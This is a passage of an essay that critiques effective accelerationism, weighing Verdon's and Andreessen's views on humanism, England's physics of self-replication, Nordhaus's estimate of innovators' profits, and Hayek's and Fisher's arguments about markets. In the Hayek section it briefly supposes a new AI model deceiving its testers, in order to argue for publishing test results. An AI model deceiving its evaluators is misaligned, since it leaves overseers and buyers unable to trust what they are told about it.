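A better way to decide is to ask the same four questions about Verdon's and Andreessen's statements: who is supposed to benefit from acceleration, who brings it about, what makes it good, and whether anything would be lost if humans disappeared but something more intelligent carried on. The second question tests for the humanist belief that people can direct history, and the others test for the belief that people are the measure of value.

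| Text | Who benefits | Who acts | Where value comes from | Would the loss of humans be a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon's notes, 2022 | Civilisation and intelligence in any physical form | An adaptive process, which people can help or hinder | Thermodynamics, according to Verdon, though he also prizes consciousness | Not if conscious successors carried on |
| Andreessen's manifesto, 2023 | People, as buyers, workers and parents | People, working through markets | Human life and abundance | Yes |
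| Verdon with Fridman, 2023 | Nobody in particular, in the list of aims | Builders and founders, encouraged by a hopeful movement | Qualities of a process, such as novelty and speed | Not by the listed aims |
| Verdon with Hsu, 2026 | Everyone, he hopes, but he measures success by civilisation | Individuals can steer the process but cannot stop it | Persistence, free energy and intelligence | He wants to avoid suffering, but gives the species no special claim |

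Andreessen's answers are humanist throughout. He writes in the manifesto that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. He also calls preventable deaths a form of murder, which suggests he thinks each human life counts. He lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes, but even Torres reads this as a disagreement about which risks are real. Andreessen sees the people who want to slow technology down as the greater danger to our future.

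Verdon's notes are harder to read as humanist. A commenter on beff's post imagined a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but thinks it would be wrong, because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to feed younger living things. Verdon would disagree with the doctor, since he wants life to grow. But he would have to explain why this patient matters as well as the total amount of life, and he gives no reason in the notes.

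None of the aims Guillaume Verdon listed on the Fridman podcast, such as novelty and speed, is in itself a benefit to anyone, although people may well enjoy the results. Yet he plainly thought individuals could change the course of events. He wanted to spread optimism, and in the transcript published by LZN (2026), Fridman introduces him as someone who regards Jeff Bezos as one of the most important humans alive. An antihumanist in Land's style would have little reason to rank Bezos so highly, since in that view someone else would have filled the same role for capital.

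Verdon gave his fullest answer in the 2026 interview, because Hsu asked him almost exactly the fourth question. Hsu described someone who accepts that the universe tends towards greater intelligence but is attached to "this ape body" and thinks that nothing could compensate for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said that he understood. He said that we evolved to want our genes and ideas to survive, and that our ancestors would have died out otherwise. But he thinks we should also step back from the competition among tribes and subcultures to persist, and notice that we are all made of the same rare kind of matter. For this reason he wants a "substrate-agnostic morality", one that applies regardless of what a mind is made of. He is interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines as well as aligning machines with us.

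Hsu pressed Verdon, saying that the doomers would veto any future in which the ape-like thing goes away. Verdon replied with a version of "Accelerate or die". He said that evolution would keep changing us even if we shut down every machine, and that people who changed very fast to keep up would have less and less in common with the humans they started from.

This reply conflates slow evolution with rapid replacement. Our descendants could change gradually over a hundred thousand years without anyone dying early or losing their home, but if machines displace us within a few decades, living people will bear the loss. Someone can understand evolution and still accept the first while objecting to the second.

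Hsu imagined aliens visiting today and finding some cities, some satellites and a probe or two that had left the solar system. He said they would be impressed if they came back to find a civilisation capturing half of its sun's energy. Hsu distinguished this goal from "ape happiness" and said that reaching it might take brains very different from ours. Verdon agreed that this was a fair description of e/acc's goal, but added that we need not abandon human brains. They run on about 20 watts, far less than a leading AI model needs, and he thinks that biology is "totally underexplored".

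He also kept returning to what people would gain from AI, which he said could lengthen our lives, improve our health and help us settle Mars. If we adapted to Mars by natural selection alone, millions of people might be born, suffer and die so that a few could survive, and he would rather engineer the changes. In the same conversation, he said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, though he still wants to avoid causing it unnecessarily.

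Verdon seems to hold two views about how much control people have over progress. He told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". Later, he said that e/acc is partly about realising that the world is "way more steerable than you think". The two views are compatible if individuals can change the speed and route of progress but not its general direction. But he also fears that a world government could crush AI development and leave humanity stuck in a dark age, and that fear makes little sense if nobody can stop progress. In practice, Verdon's humanism shows more in his view of who makes history than in his view of who should benefit from it.

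### Dropping the species, keeping the values

Perhaps the critics can still find humanism in Verdon's values, if not in whom he wants to benefit. On this reading, he no longer needs humans to exist, but he wants the future to contain consciousness, civilisation and utility, which are things that humans care about. Physics alone doesn't explain why he prefers these to stars, which turn far more free energy into entropy than any city does, or to dead rocks, which can persist for billions of years.

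In the 2022 notes, he assures readers that conscious machines would outcompete "zombie" ones, which supports this reading. If capturing energy were all that mattered, nobody would need this assurance, because a zombie civilisation that captured more energy would be better than ours. Torres quotes Verdon and a colleague saying that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome". If Verdon really believes this, he values consciousness for its own sake and treats energy as at most a means or a rough measure.

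Verdon may have made a similar slip when Hsu asked him for a nightmare scenario. He described a world government with a single powerful AI that manipulates everyone's opinions, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." One reason he gave fits his theory, since he argued that a stagnant society would eventually fail to stop an asteroid. But he also said that it would be "no way to live", and he wants everybody to control their own fate. Those are ordinary liberal values, which people held long before anyone proposed to measure civilisation by its energy use, and would probably still hold if somebody proved that tyrannies last longer.

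So Verdon does rely on values that he has not derived from physics. Whether they make him a humanist depends on what the word means. If every value a human holds is humanist, then Land's love of runaway intelligence is humanist too, and the word no longer distinguishes anybody. A more useful definition counts a value as human-centred only if it concerns human beings in particular. Valuing consciousness does not meet that test, since cats are presumably conscious and machines might be one day. Someone who would save a thousand conscious machines before one human family, because there are more of them, has a familiar reason but is not putting human beings first.

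Lê could reply that this is too generous to Verdon. Land wanted to undermine our habit of modelling reality on ourselves, and someone who imagines the far future as conscious, civilised and useful has filled it with enlarged versions of us. This objection is reasonable, and it makes e/acc guilty of anthropomorphism, or seeing human features in things that may not have them. But people can imagine their successors in their own image and still be content to be succeeded, as many parents are. Critics who call Verdon a hidden humanist are right that he hides his values behind physics, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he would protect us.

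### Humanism in the open

Jason Crawford openly states his standard at the start of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*: human life, well-being and agency, meaning people's power to choose and shape their own lives. He calls his attitude "solutionism" to distinguish it from complacent optimism and defeatist pessimism. He argues that problems are real, and that new technology causes some of them, but that people can solve them if they make the effort. Because progress is something people do, it can stop if they no longer try.

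Crawford answers the four questions much as Andreessen does, and the two men admire many of the same inventions, but Crawford's optimism is easier to check. Andreessen states as a fact that the techno-capital machine works for us. By Crawford's standard, a technology that made people's lives worse or took decisions out of their hands would not count as progress, however much energy it used. Crawford also treats safety as one of the things progress should deliver, whereas Andreessen counts "trust and safety" among his enemies.

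Verdon would call this parochial. In 2026 he was still using his comparison with astronomy, and told Hsu that his critics were like people yelling at Galileo. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Galileo corrected a mistake about where the planets are, and no observation can show that a child in Lagos matters less than a computer orbiting the sun. A humanist can agree that the universe is indifferent to us and conclude that we should therefore care about one another.

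Conscious machines would be a harder case for Crawford. If they could suffer and make plans, a standard that counts only human life would exclude them, and not being human is a weak reason for exclusion. The Palladium essayist similarly warns that people who try to preserve humanity exactly as we know it will turn humanism "from open-ended starting point to dogmatic conclusion". Crawford does not ask for humanity to be preserved unchanged, but humanists still have to say what about human beings deserves protection.

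### Negarestani's refusal to choose

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks that humanists and Land's followers have both answered this question badly. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he argues that both assume humans have a fixed nature, which humanists revere and antihumanists attack. Negarestani thinks that being human is a commitment. People hold themselves to standards, give one another reasons, discover that they were wrong and change, sometimes changing the standards too. He calls this power of revision "the inhuman", a confusing name for something within us, because it keeps taking us beyond our present idea of ourselves.

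It follows that being human does not depend on biology. Negarestani calls it "a normative entitlement, a transferable right", which anything could acquire if it became able to make judgements and answer for them. Verdon could agree with this, but for Negarestani the transfer also brings duties. If a machine can bind itself by norms, we must not dominate it or treat it as a tool. If it can't, calling it superintelligent gives it no authority over us, because nobody can question or correct it.

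He criticizes Land most, for treating success in competition as a justification. The fact that something survived does not show that it deserved to, or even what the process was selecting for, since winners have many features that had nothing to do with their winning. Nor does depending on something make it our goal. A writer needs oxygen to write, but does not secretly want oxygen more than writing. This is a good reply to Lê's claim that power was the real goal all along.

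Negarestani does not discuss e/acc in this part of his argument, but some of it applies directly to Verdon. Verdon told Hsu that being an accelerationist gives people "a literal evolutionary advantage", while a doomer who retreats to a bunker drops out of the gene pool and the culture. If he is right, there will be more accelerationists in the future, but that would not make them right about AI, just as having many children does not prove that the parents' religion is true. By Negarestani's standard, Verdon does better when he goes to Berkeley to argue with people who disagree with him, which he says he enjoys.

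Negarestani's answers to the four questions would be unusual. The beneficiaries would be all beings that can give and respond to reasons, and they would act together through institutions that let them find and repair mistakes. Value would come from standards that anyone affected could challenge. If machines wiped us out, they would wrong beings entitled to an answer, no matter how intelligent the machines were or how much energy they later captured. Verdon has no comparable way to explain what would be wrong with our extinction, apart from the suffering, which he doubts is objective.

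Negarestani wrote the essay as a polemic for a live audience, and it makes Land seem more dogmatic than he was when he admitted his doubts to Lê. A bigger problem is that babies and people with severe dementia cannot exchange reasons, yet most of us think they matter as much as anyone else. Negarestani could extend the entitlement to them because they belong to a community of reasoners, but a machine that can reason might then have a stronger claim in its own right than a newborn. Crawford avoids this problem because his standard is human life.

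## Is growth shown to be good, or assumed?

Jason Crawford wants growth because it has made human lives longer and better. Verdon looks to thermodynamics for a reason that would hold even for beings who aren't human. Andreessen's reason is economic. Physicists can check the science Verdon relies on, and economists have data on much of what Andreessen claims, so nobody has to take either argument on trust.

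### What England's formula means

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same to us. A hot cup of coffee cools because there are vastly more ways to spread its heat around the room than to keep it in the cup. While the coffee is hot, some of its energy is free, because the difference in temperature could in principle run a tiny engine. Once the coffee has cooled, all the energy is still in the room, but no engine can use it. Physicists call this loss dissipation, and it raises the total entropy.

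Living things stay organised by dissipating free energy from food or sunlight. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) tried to calculate the minimum energy something must dissipate to copy itself. He built on a 1999 result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which relates the heat a process releases to the odds against it running backwards. The essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, on the Rationalist forum LessWrong, illustrates this with billiards. The balls stop because friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to rewind, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat in one coordinated push, which is possible but extremely unlikely.

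The odds of a process over its exact reverse grow exponentially with the entropy it adds to its surroundings. In physicists' natural units, a process that adds 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and one that adds 20 units is nearly 500 million times as likely as its reverse.

England applied this to anything that replicates, from a molecule to a bacterium:

1. A replicator makes copies of itself at a rate g.
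2. A new copy can also turn back into the ingredients it came from, at a rate δ.
3. The population grows only if g is larger than δ, so copying has to be likelier than its reverse.
4. A process that is likelier than its reverse must produce entropy, and the minimum is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

total entropy production ≥ ln(g/δ)

The total includes the heat the replicator gives off and any change in the system's entropy. A durable replicator has a low δ, so it must dissipate more than a fragile one that copies itself at the same rate.

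England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that other researchers had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself quickly. It doubles in about an hour, and he took its half-life to be four years, or about 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is roughly 10.5, and England gives the corresponding minimum heat as 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases about 10, which is fairly close to that limit. DNA would last some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. That is more heat than the same reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed. England notes that this fits older arguments that life began with RNA.

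### A minimum cost is not a preference

Verdon took from England's work the idea that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, but the 2013 formula does not imply this. Every flight from London to New York must burn a minimum amount of fuel, but it doesn't follow that airlines prefer the planes that burn the most. The exponential odds also compare a process only with its own reverse, not with everything else that might have happened. Most houses don't burn down, even though a house fire produces a great deal of entropy and practically never runs backwards.

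The paper gives Verdon some support. England writes that if two replicators are equally durable and equally organised, the one that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster, but it won't necessarily do so. He estimates that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the thermodynamic minimum of heat, and adds that thermodynamics might allow it to grow dramatically faster without giving off any more. The speed of its chemical machinery probably limits its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

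A replicator can also do well by being fragile, because the minimum entropy it must produce per copy depends only on the ratio of its copying rate to its decay rate. Suppose one replicator makes 10 copies an hour for every one that decays, and another makes 1,000 for every 100 that decay. The ratio is 10 in both cases, so the minimum is the same, but the second grows a hundred times as fast. England concludes that one strategy for "success" is to be simpler and quicker to fall apart. This is awkward for anyone who expects thermodynamics to favour greater and smarter civilisations, since the same formula could favour simple, fragile things like mould.

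England also describes the growth of the bacteria in his example as a "mere transient" on the way to equilibrium, by which time they will have overgrown their container, starved and disintegrated.

Even the minimum may not constrain real organisms. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) points out that England's δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its exact ingredients, whereas most replicators decay into something else. For the RNA molecule, England used the rate at which water breaks it, which is not the reverse of the copying reaction. He assumed the true reverse would be slower, but Kolchinsky cites experiments in which the true reverse took as little as a minute per unit of RNA because the solution contained plenty of the copying reaction's by-product.

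For *E. coli*, the minimum is trivial. About one bacterium in 2,000 dies per generation, and at that death rate the formula requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. That is less than the 20 or so units produced by breaking up a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. England estimates that a division actually produces about 330 billion units.

Kolchinsky also shows that no replicator can both grow and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. Extending England's formula to a population of n replicators adds ln(n) to the minimum entropy produced in making each new copy, so this minimum would rise without limit as the population grew, although the chemistry of making a copy stays the same. Kolchinsky accepts England's general method and objects only to this use of it. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a set of remarks on England's paper, derives his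 basic relation differently and calls the physical principles credible.

Verdon's notes rely more directly on England's later theory of dissipative adaptation, which concerns matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy. According to the theory, the more dissipative of two possible outcomes is more likely, other things being equal. The LessWrong essay finds no mistake in the derivation. But other things are seldom equal. Dissipation is one of four terms in England's equation, and the others depend on details such as how much energy each outcome stores and how easily chemical reactions could undo it. Nobody can calculate these for a whole planet. Mercury has no life, though it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does.

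England made a similar concession in a 2015 paper, which a commenter on the essay quotes. He wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", and that we can't generally assume dissipation will keep increasing.

The theory also doesn't cover the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. On that scale, living things produce almost no entropy compared with black holes. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and saves an inhabited system by preventing two black holes, each three times the mass of the sun, from merging nearby. The rescue would avert more entropy than the civilisation could produce in three trillion years. Someone who judged civilisations by the entropy they create would have to call the rescue a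 catastrophe.

Verdon can fairly say that he never wanted entropy for its own sake. In the notes he wants civilisation to turn free energy into "utility", and by 2026 he was relying more on Karl Friston's work than on England's. But if utility is the goal, somebody has to decide what counts as useful and to whom, which can't be derived from thermodynamics.

England does not appear to have commented publicly on e/acc. In an interview with Nautilus about his book *Every Life Is on Fire*, which also draws on the Hebrew Scriptures, he said that the relation between life and energy is more than a scientific issue. At the end of the 2013 paper, he says that self-replication is visible only once an observer decides how to classify the "self". People have to choose which patterns to count before they can ask whether those patterns are spreading, and Verdon chose intelligence and civilisation.

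### From "is" to "ought"

Even if Verdon's physics were right and matter did tend towards larger and smarter civilisations, he would need another premise to conclude that we should help. Nature also used to kill a large share of human infants, as the LessWrong essay observes, and we did not take that as guidance. The essay adds that people who fall out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. By contrast, a tendency that needs supporters on Twitter can't be that strong.

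A reader's comment under beff's notes makes the same point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. He spends the visit explaining how her decaying body will contribute to processes such as nitrogen mineralization. His chemistry may all be correct, but she would still be right to find another doctor, because a description of what will happen to her body if she dies, however detailed, gives her no reason to die.

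A defender's easiest answer is that the universe tends towards life and intelligence, so the doctor has misread it and should treat her. This answer already assumes that growth is better, because thermodynamics describes decay at least as well as growth, and the defender calls only growth the universe's will.

E/acc's stronger reply is that systems that do not grow lose out to systems that do. Verdon argues in the notes that an adaptive system will eventually start "outperforming a static one". A society that let curable patients die would lose workers, parents and inventors, and its neighbours would overtake it. Many peoples have lost their land to others with better weapons and more ships. Whatever we value, somebody who values it has to be around to protect it. On this view, we need growth to keep anything else we value for long, so even people who care nothing for thermodynamics have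 a reason to want it.

This argument does show that if a society has rivals, and growth makes those rivals stronger, then a society that wants to last has a reason to grow. One can accept this without attributing a will to the universe.

But this justifies treating the patient only because she is useful. Suppose she is 85, retired, and needs treatment that costs more than she will ever produce. Competition with the neighbours gives the society no reason to treat her, and perhaps a reason not to. Most of us think her doctor should treat her anyway.

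Competition can also force people to do things that make everyone worse off. If most riders in a cycling race take drugs, a clean rider will probably lose, which is a reason to test the riders but doesn't show that the drugs are good for them. Firms and countries that accelerate only because others do might likewise all prefer an agreement to slow down. Verdon thinks any authority able to enforce such an agreement would be worse than the race. He may be right, but that political claim needs political evidence.

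Verdon also can't easily use the threat of displacement to argue for growth. That threat frightens people who want humanity, or their own culture, to survive, but he says he has no special loyalty to the human form and is content for conscious machines to carry on in our place. By that standard, it would be no loss if such machines displaced a humanity that refused to grow.

Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 400 million years with little change in their basic form, so growing larger and smarter is not the only way to persist. The argument is weakest on speed. Verdon is right that most free energy lies outside the solar system, but nearly all of it will still be there in a thousand years. Delay has its own dangers, since a war or an asteroid could end civilisation before it spreads, so anyone who wants life to last has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of rushing. Many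 of the people Verdon calls doomers also want intelligent life to last, and they favour caution because they think rushing is more dangerous. England's work does not help to decide which danger is greater.

### The 2% that innovators keep

Andreessen's case rests on what technology has already done for people. Global life expectancy at birth was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is above 70 today. Two centuries ago about four in ten children died before they were five, and fewer than one in twenty do now. Average income has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

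Andreessen's claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is exaggerated but largely true. Growth was not the only cause of progress, because governments and charities brought vaccines and clean water to many people who were still poor. But the research and the pipes had to be paid for, and rich societies had the money.

To show that the public gets most of the benefit, he cites the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus derived equations for the extra profits that firms make by keeping some of the returns from an innovation. He estimated the size of these profits from data on the American economy outside farming and concluded that firms keep only a minuscule fraction of what society gains.

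The 2% depends on how much of the gain a firm captures at first and how quickly rivals erode that share. In a 2004 version of the study, which covered 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus put the initial share at about 7% and the loss at about 20% a year. Suppose a company finds a way to make a chair for $10 less. At these rates, it keeps about 70 cents of the saving at first, 56 cents a year later and 45 cents the year after that. Customers get the rest, and they keep benefiting long after the company's advantage is gone. Nordhaus estimated the innovator's share over the whole life of an innovation at about 2.2%.

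Andreessen rounds this to 2% and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate is good evidence against the view that inventors and investors capture most of technology's value. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular technology, such as advanced AI, will be good for people.

The share that companies keep is an average, and it is low because rivals usually copy a good idea. A company that rivals can't copy, like the "highly defensible" ones Andreessen praised in 2011, can keep more.

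The estimate also doesn't show who gets the other 98%. Suppose a translation program saves ten million readers $20 a year each and costs 1,000 translators their $50,000 salaries. The readers gain $200 million and the translators lose $50 million, for a net gain of $150 million. The readers could compensate the translators and still come out ahead, but the market doesn't make them, and a translator who loses a salary and saves $20 has not received philanthropy in any ordinary sense.

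Harm to people outside the market is also missing. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and drivers probably received most of the benefit, as Nordhaus's average would suggest. But it also damaged the brains of children whose parents may not have owned a car. The ratio of public benefit to private profit can look high even when a product harms other people. Nordhaus is an odd authority to cite in an argument that overlooks such harm, since he won the Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on the economics of climate change, which is perhaps the largest example.

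Finally, the data come from a period when firms needed a great many workers. Most customers earned their money by working, so they gained from lower prices on top of their wages. Technology that replaced most labour would break the link between being a customer and earning a wage, and an average from 1948 to 2001 can't show what would happen next. Southey's example of turkeys content with their rations before Thanksgiving illustrates a similar problem, since their past treatment doesn't show what will happen to them.

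Andreessen describes the value that innovators create but don't keep as philanthropy. Many economists draw a different lesson from estimates like this one. If innovators keep so little of what they create, they will probably invest too little in research, which is a standard argument for governments to fund more of it.

### Growth, well-being and pay

Some economists doubt that rich countries need more growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) name effective accelerationism as an influence on how companies develop AI. They write from the perspective of post-growth economics, whose supporters want wealthy nations to aim for well-being, fairness and a healthy environment instead of higher GDP. But they also stress that billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

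They give three reasons for wealthy countries to abandon growth as a goal. Economic activity uses energy and materials, and humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which scientists think the Earth stays safe for humans. Extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. Growth in rich countries has also been slowing for a long time.

The environmental reason is the strongest. Andreessen hopes technology will let us consume far more while doing less damage, but efficiency often leads people to consume more. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of a factory that becomes much more efficient. Production gets cheaper, so its owners make and sell substantially more. Andreessen's answer is abundant nuclear power, which would cut carbon emissions but wouldn't reduce the demand for land, metals and water. His plan to multiply everyone's energy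 use a thousandfold would probably increase that demand.

Their claim about income is more doubtful. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness in the United States stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth's data later contradicted this, and in 2023 he, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the least happy. But going from $30,000 to $60,000 helps about as much as going from $60,000 to $120,000, so an extra dollar does much more for a poor person than for a rich one. More growth in a rich country is therefore worth something, but how much depends heavily on who gets the extra income.

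The slowdown is hardly an argument against growth, since Andreessen also thinks technological progress has been slow for fifty years and sees this as a reason to speed it up.

O'Neill and colleagues cite a systematic review of AI's expected effects on well-being, in which about half the studies predicted benefits and half predicted harm. The predictions were most positive for income, health and people's cognitive abilities, and most negative for inequality, employment and social relationships. Counting studies is a crude way to weigh evidence, but the division suggests that AI could raise total income while many people lose out, a possibility Andreessen's argument tends to omit.

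Their boldest claim is less convincing. They write that developing human-level AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training it "to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But engineers train AI systems on particular tasks, and a company's pursuit of profit does not automatically become a goal of its software. The profit motive does influence which systems the company builds and how carefully it tests them, and that is already reason to worry.

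Recent American figures give some support to people who worry about distribution. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, published in the International Business Times that December, reported this figure and said 2026 was on track to be the first year that employees' share fell below half since records began in 1929.

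Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 104 and the workers' share slips from 51% to 50%, their pay rises from 51 to 52, or about 2%. The share had also been drifting down for decades before people used chatbots at work, and it leaves out what employees earn from stocks and pension funds. But in this example workers' pay grows only half as fast as the economy. If that continued for decades, Andreessen's claim that growth reaches people through better-paid work would become much less reassuring.

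White-collar jobs are a more direct test, because AI is best at office work. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report also estimated that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. It attributes the shortfall from trend to people never being hired, not to layoffs.

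They name AI as a possible cause, and these figures can't support a stronger claim. The size of the gap depends on how well the old trend would have held without AI. Many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made them reluctant to hire more. The count of 700,000 also starts in April 2023, when AI systems could do very little office work without constant help. AI may explain more of the recent losses than of the early ones, but a single total can't separate the two.

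Andreessen assumes that growth reaches people through wages. The two figures are a reminder that it doesn't have to, though they don't show that growth has stopped being good for people. For a future in which AI replaces most labour, O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income, partly so that people could still afford what the machines produce. Andreessen rejects a basic income because he thinks people need to be useful. They probably do, but people whose work nobody will buy would still need an income to live on.

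## Do markets and technology firms know best?

Verdon argues that nobody at the top of any hierarchy knows enough to plan for a whole society, so competition should decide which technologies and organisations succeed. Critics of effective accelerationism often say that its supporters trust technology companies to know what is good for everyone, which is unfair to Verdon. In the 2022 notes, writing as beff, he puts corporations in the same category as states, and his objections to central control apply to both. A chief executive hears bad news late, after several layers of managers have softened it, and a corrupt one can ruin a company much as a corrupt minister can ruin a department.

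Verdon expects companies to make stupid decisions often, so pointing them out is no objection to his view. He thinks many firms try different things, and the ones that guess right get the resources to grow.

### The argument from dispersed knowledge

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version of this argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He was answering some economists who thought that a planning office could replace the market if it had enough data and could solve enough equations. Hayek argued that nobody could supply the data. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who know these things could rarely put them all in a report, and the report would be out of date by the time it arrived.

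Hayek uses tin as an example. If a mine closes or somebody discovers a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A company that makes food cans on another continent doesn't need to know which happened. It uses thinner sheets or switches to another material, which leaves more tin for people who can't do without it. Thousands of firms respond sensibly in this way, though most never hear why the price rose.

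Andreessen takes this argument from Hayek openly. Verdon mentions neither Hayek nor prices in the notes, although prices are central to Hayek's version. He argues from chaos and the decay of information that planners will fail, and from selection among competitors that markets will succeed. This makes his argument more general, since it could also apply to rival governments or cultures, but it lacks Hayek's explanation of how scattered knowledge reaches the people who need it.

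Hayek also recognized a limit to his argument, which e/acc's supporters tend to leave out. A price reflects only the costs that somebody has to pay. If a smelter poisons a river and doesn't have to compensate the people downstream, tin will be too cheap, and can makers who respond sensibly to the price will add to the pollution. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek cited factory smoke and deforestation as problems that the price system handles badly, and he accepted rules on poisonous substances. Someone can therefore agree with everything he wrote about planning and still want safety rules for AI.

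AI fits the argument poorly for another reason. Thousands of people each know a little about the demand for tin, but when a new AI model deceives its testers, only a few people in one company know at first. Regulators don't know, as Verdon would expect, but neither do customers, so the information can't affect what they are willing to pay. A law that made companies publish their test results would give buyers information that the market needs to work well, while still leaving prices to the market rather than a planner.

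Verdon's point about chaos also applies to technology. If nobody can foresee more than a step or two of a new rule's consequences, nobody can foresee much more of a new technology's. That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer small, reversible experiments, which are common in ordinary markets. When a bad restaurant closes, for example, its customers eat somewhere else. The same uncertainty does little to justify an irreversible experiment, whoever runs it.

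### When the winner is not the best

Critics' stronger objection is that e/acc treats whatever wins in the market as good. Verdon writes in the notes that under capitalism, resources typically go to organisations that have "utility" for civilisation. If utility means whatever helps an organisation win resources, his claim is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to welcome the result. If it means something else, such as health or knowledge, Verdon needs evidence that the winners provide it.

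The closest Verdon comes to a proof is Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem. As he puts it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely the members differ. In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. The nearest equivalent for a firm is its growth factor, the number by which its size is multiplied each year.

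Suppose three firms each sell $100 million worth of goods a year. One doesn't grow at all, one grows by 5% a year and one by 10%, so their growth factors are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, and average growth is 5%. A year later, their sales are $100 million, $105 million and $110 million. Average growth, weighted by size, is now

(0 × 100 + 5 × 105 + 10 × 110) / 315 ≈ 5.16%

The average has risen by 0.16 percentage points, although no firm has improved, because the fastest firm has become a larger part of the total. The theorem gives the same answer. The variance of the growth factors is (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) / 3, or about 0.00167. Dividing this by their mean, 1.05, gives about 0.0016, which is 0.16 percentage points. If all three firms had grown by 5%, the variance would have been zero and average growth would have stayed at 5%.

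This is why Verdon wants to protect variety. His argument is sound but incomplete, because selection also uses up variety. After 50 years, the fastest-growing of the three firms would have about 90% of the sales. Average growth would be about 9.5%, and it could never exceed 10% unless a faster-growing firm entered the market. A company that wins often enough makes society uniform, just as Verdon worries governments do.

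Biologists also interpret Fisher's theorem more narrowly than Verdon does. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly, with the environment held fixed. Fisher thought the environment was constantly getting worse for most species, partly because their competitors were improving too. A species can therefore keep evolving for a long time without getting any better at surviving.

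The theorem is even less help in judging whether growth is good for anyone. Suppose the fastest firm grows by dumping its waste, and every dollar of its sales does $2 of damage to its neighbours. The other two firms do no harm. Treating sales as a rough measure of the good that the firms do, the results in millions of dollars are:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
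| Sales of all three firms | 300 | 315 | 389 | 1,038 |
| Average growth rate | 5% | 5.16% | 5.79% | 7.76% |
| Damage by the fastest firm | 200 | 220 | 322 | 1,345 |
| Sales minus damage | 100 | 95 | 67 | −307 |

Selection raises average growth every year, exactly as before, but people as a whole become worse off. From the eleventh year on, the damage is greater than the value of everything the three firms sell.

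Damage on this scale is unusual but plausible. In 2011 William Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen relies on, calculated with Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn that air pollution from American coal-fired power plants caused damage worth more than the value the plants added to the economy. If the firm in the example did only 50 cents of damage per dollar of sales, its sales minus damage would rise from $250 million to $260 million in the first year, so society as a whole would gain from its growth. Competition can therefore do good or harm, and Fisher's theorem holds in both cases.

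Verdon could reply that a civilisation whose firms poison it will eventually lose to one that controls its firms. But this may take a very long time, and it requires a healthier rival. Drivers used leaded petrol from 1923 until 2021. Nearly every country sold it, so none could overtake the others by avoiding it, and it disappeared mainly because governments banned it.

### Whether anyone else would choose better

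O'Neill and colleagues, the post-growth economists, are concerned about e/acc's faith in technology, but more so about its "blind faith in markets". They accuse the movement of wanting to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. In their view, markets respond to what people can pay for, which is often very different from what they need, and advertisers influence even what they want. Competition also rewards AI companies for speed and profit more than for safety.

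It is unfair to call this trust in markets "blind", since Verdon and Andreessen both give reasons for it, and O'Neill and colleagues discuss only Andreessen's version. Modern markets also differ from 18th-century ones in their competition law, product liability and central banks. But the point about ability to pay is good, and Hayek's argument doesn't answer it. A can maker can infer from a rising price that tin is scarce, but prices don't reflect the hunger of people who have no money.

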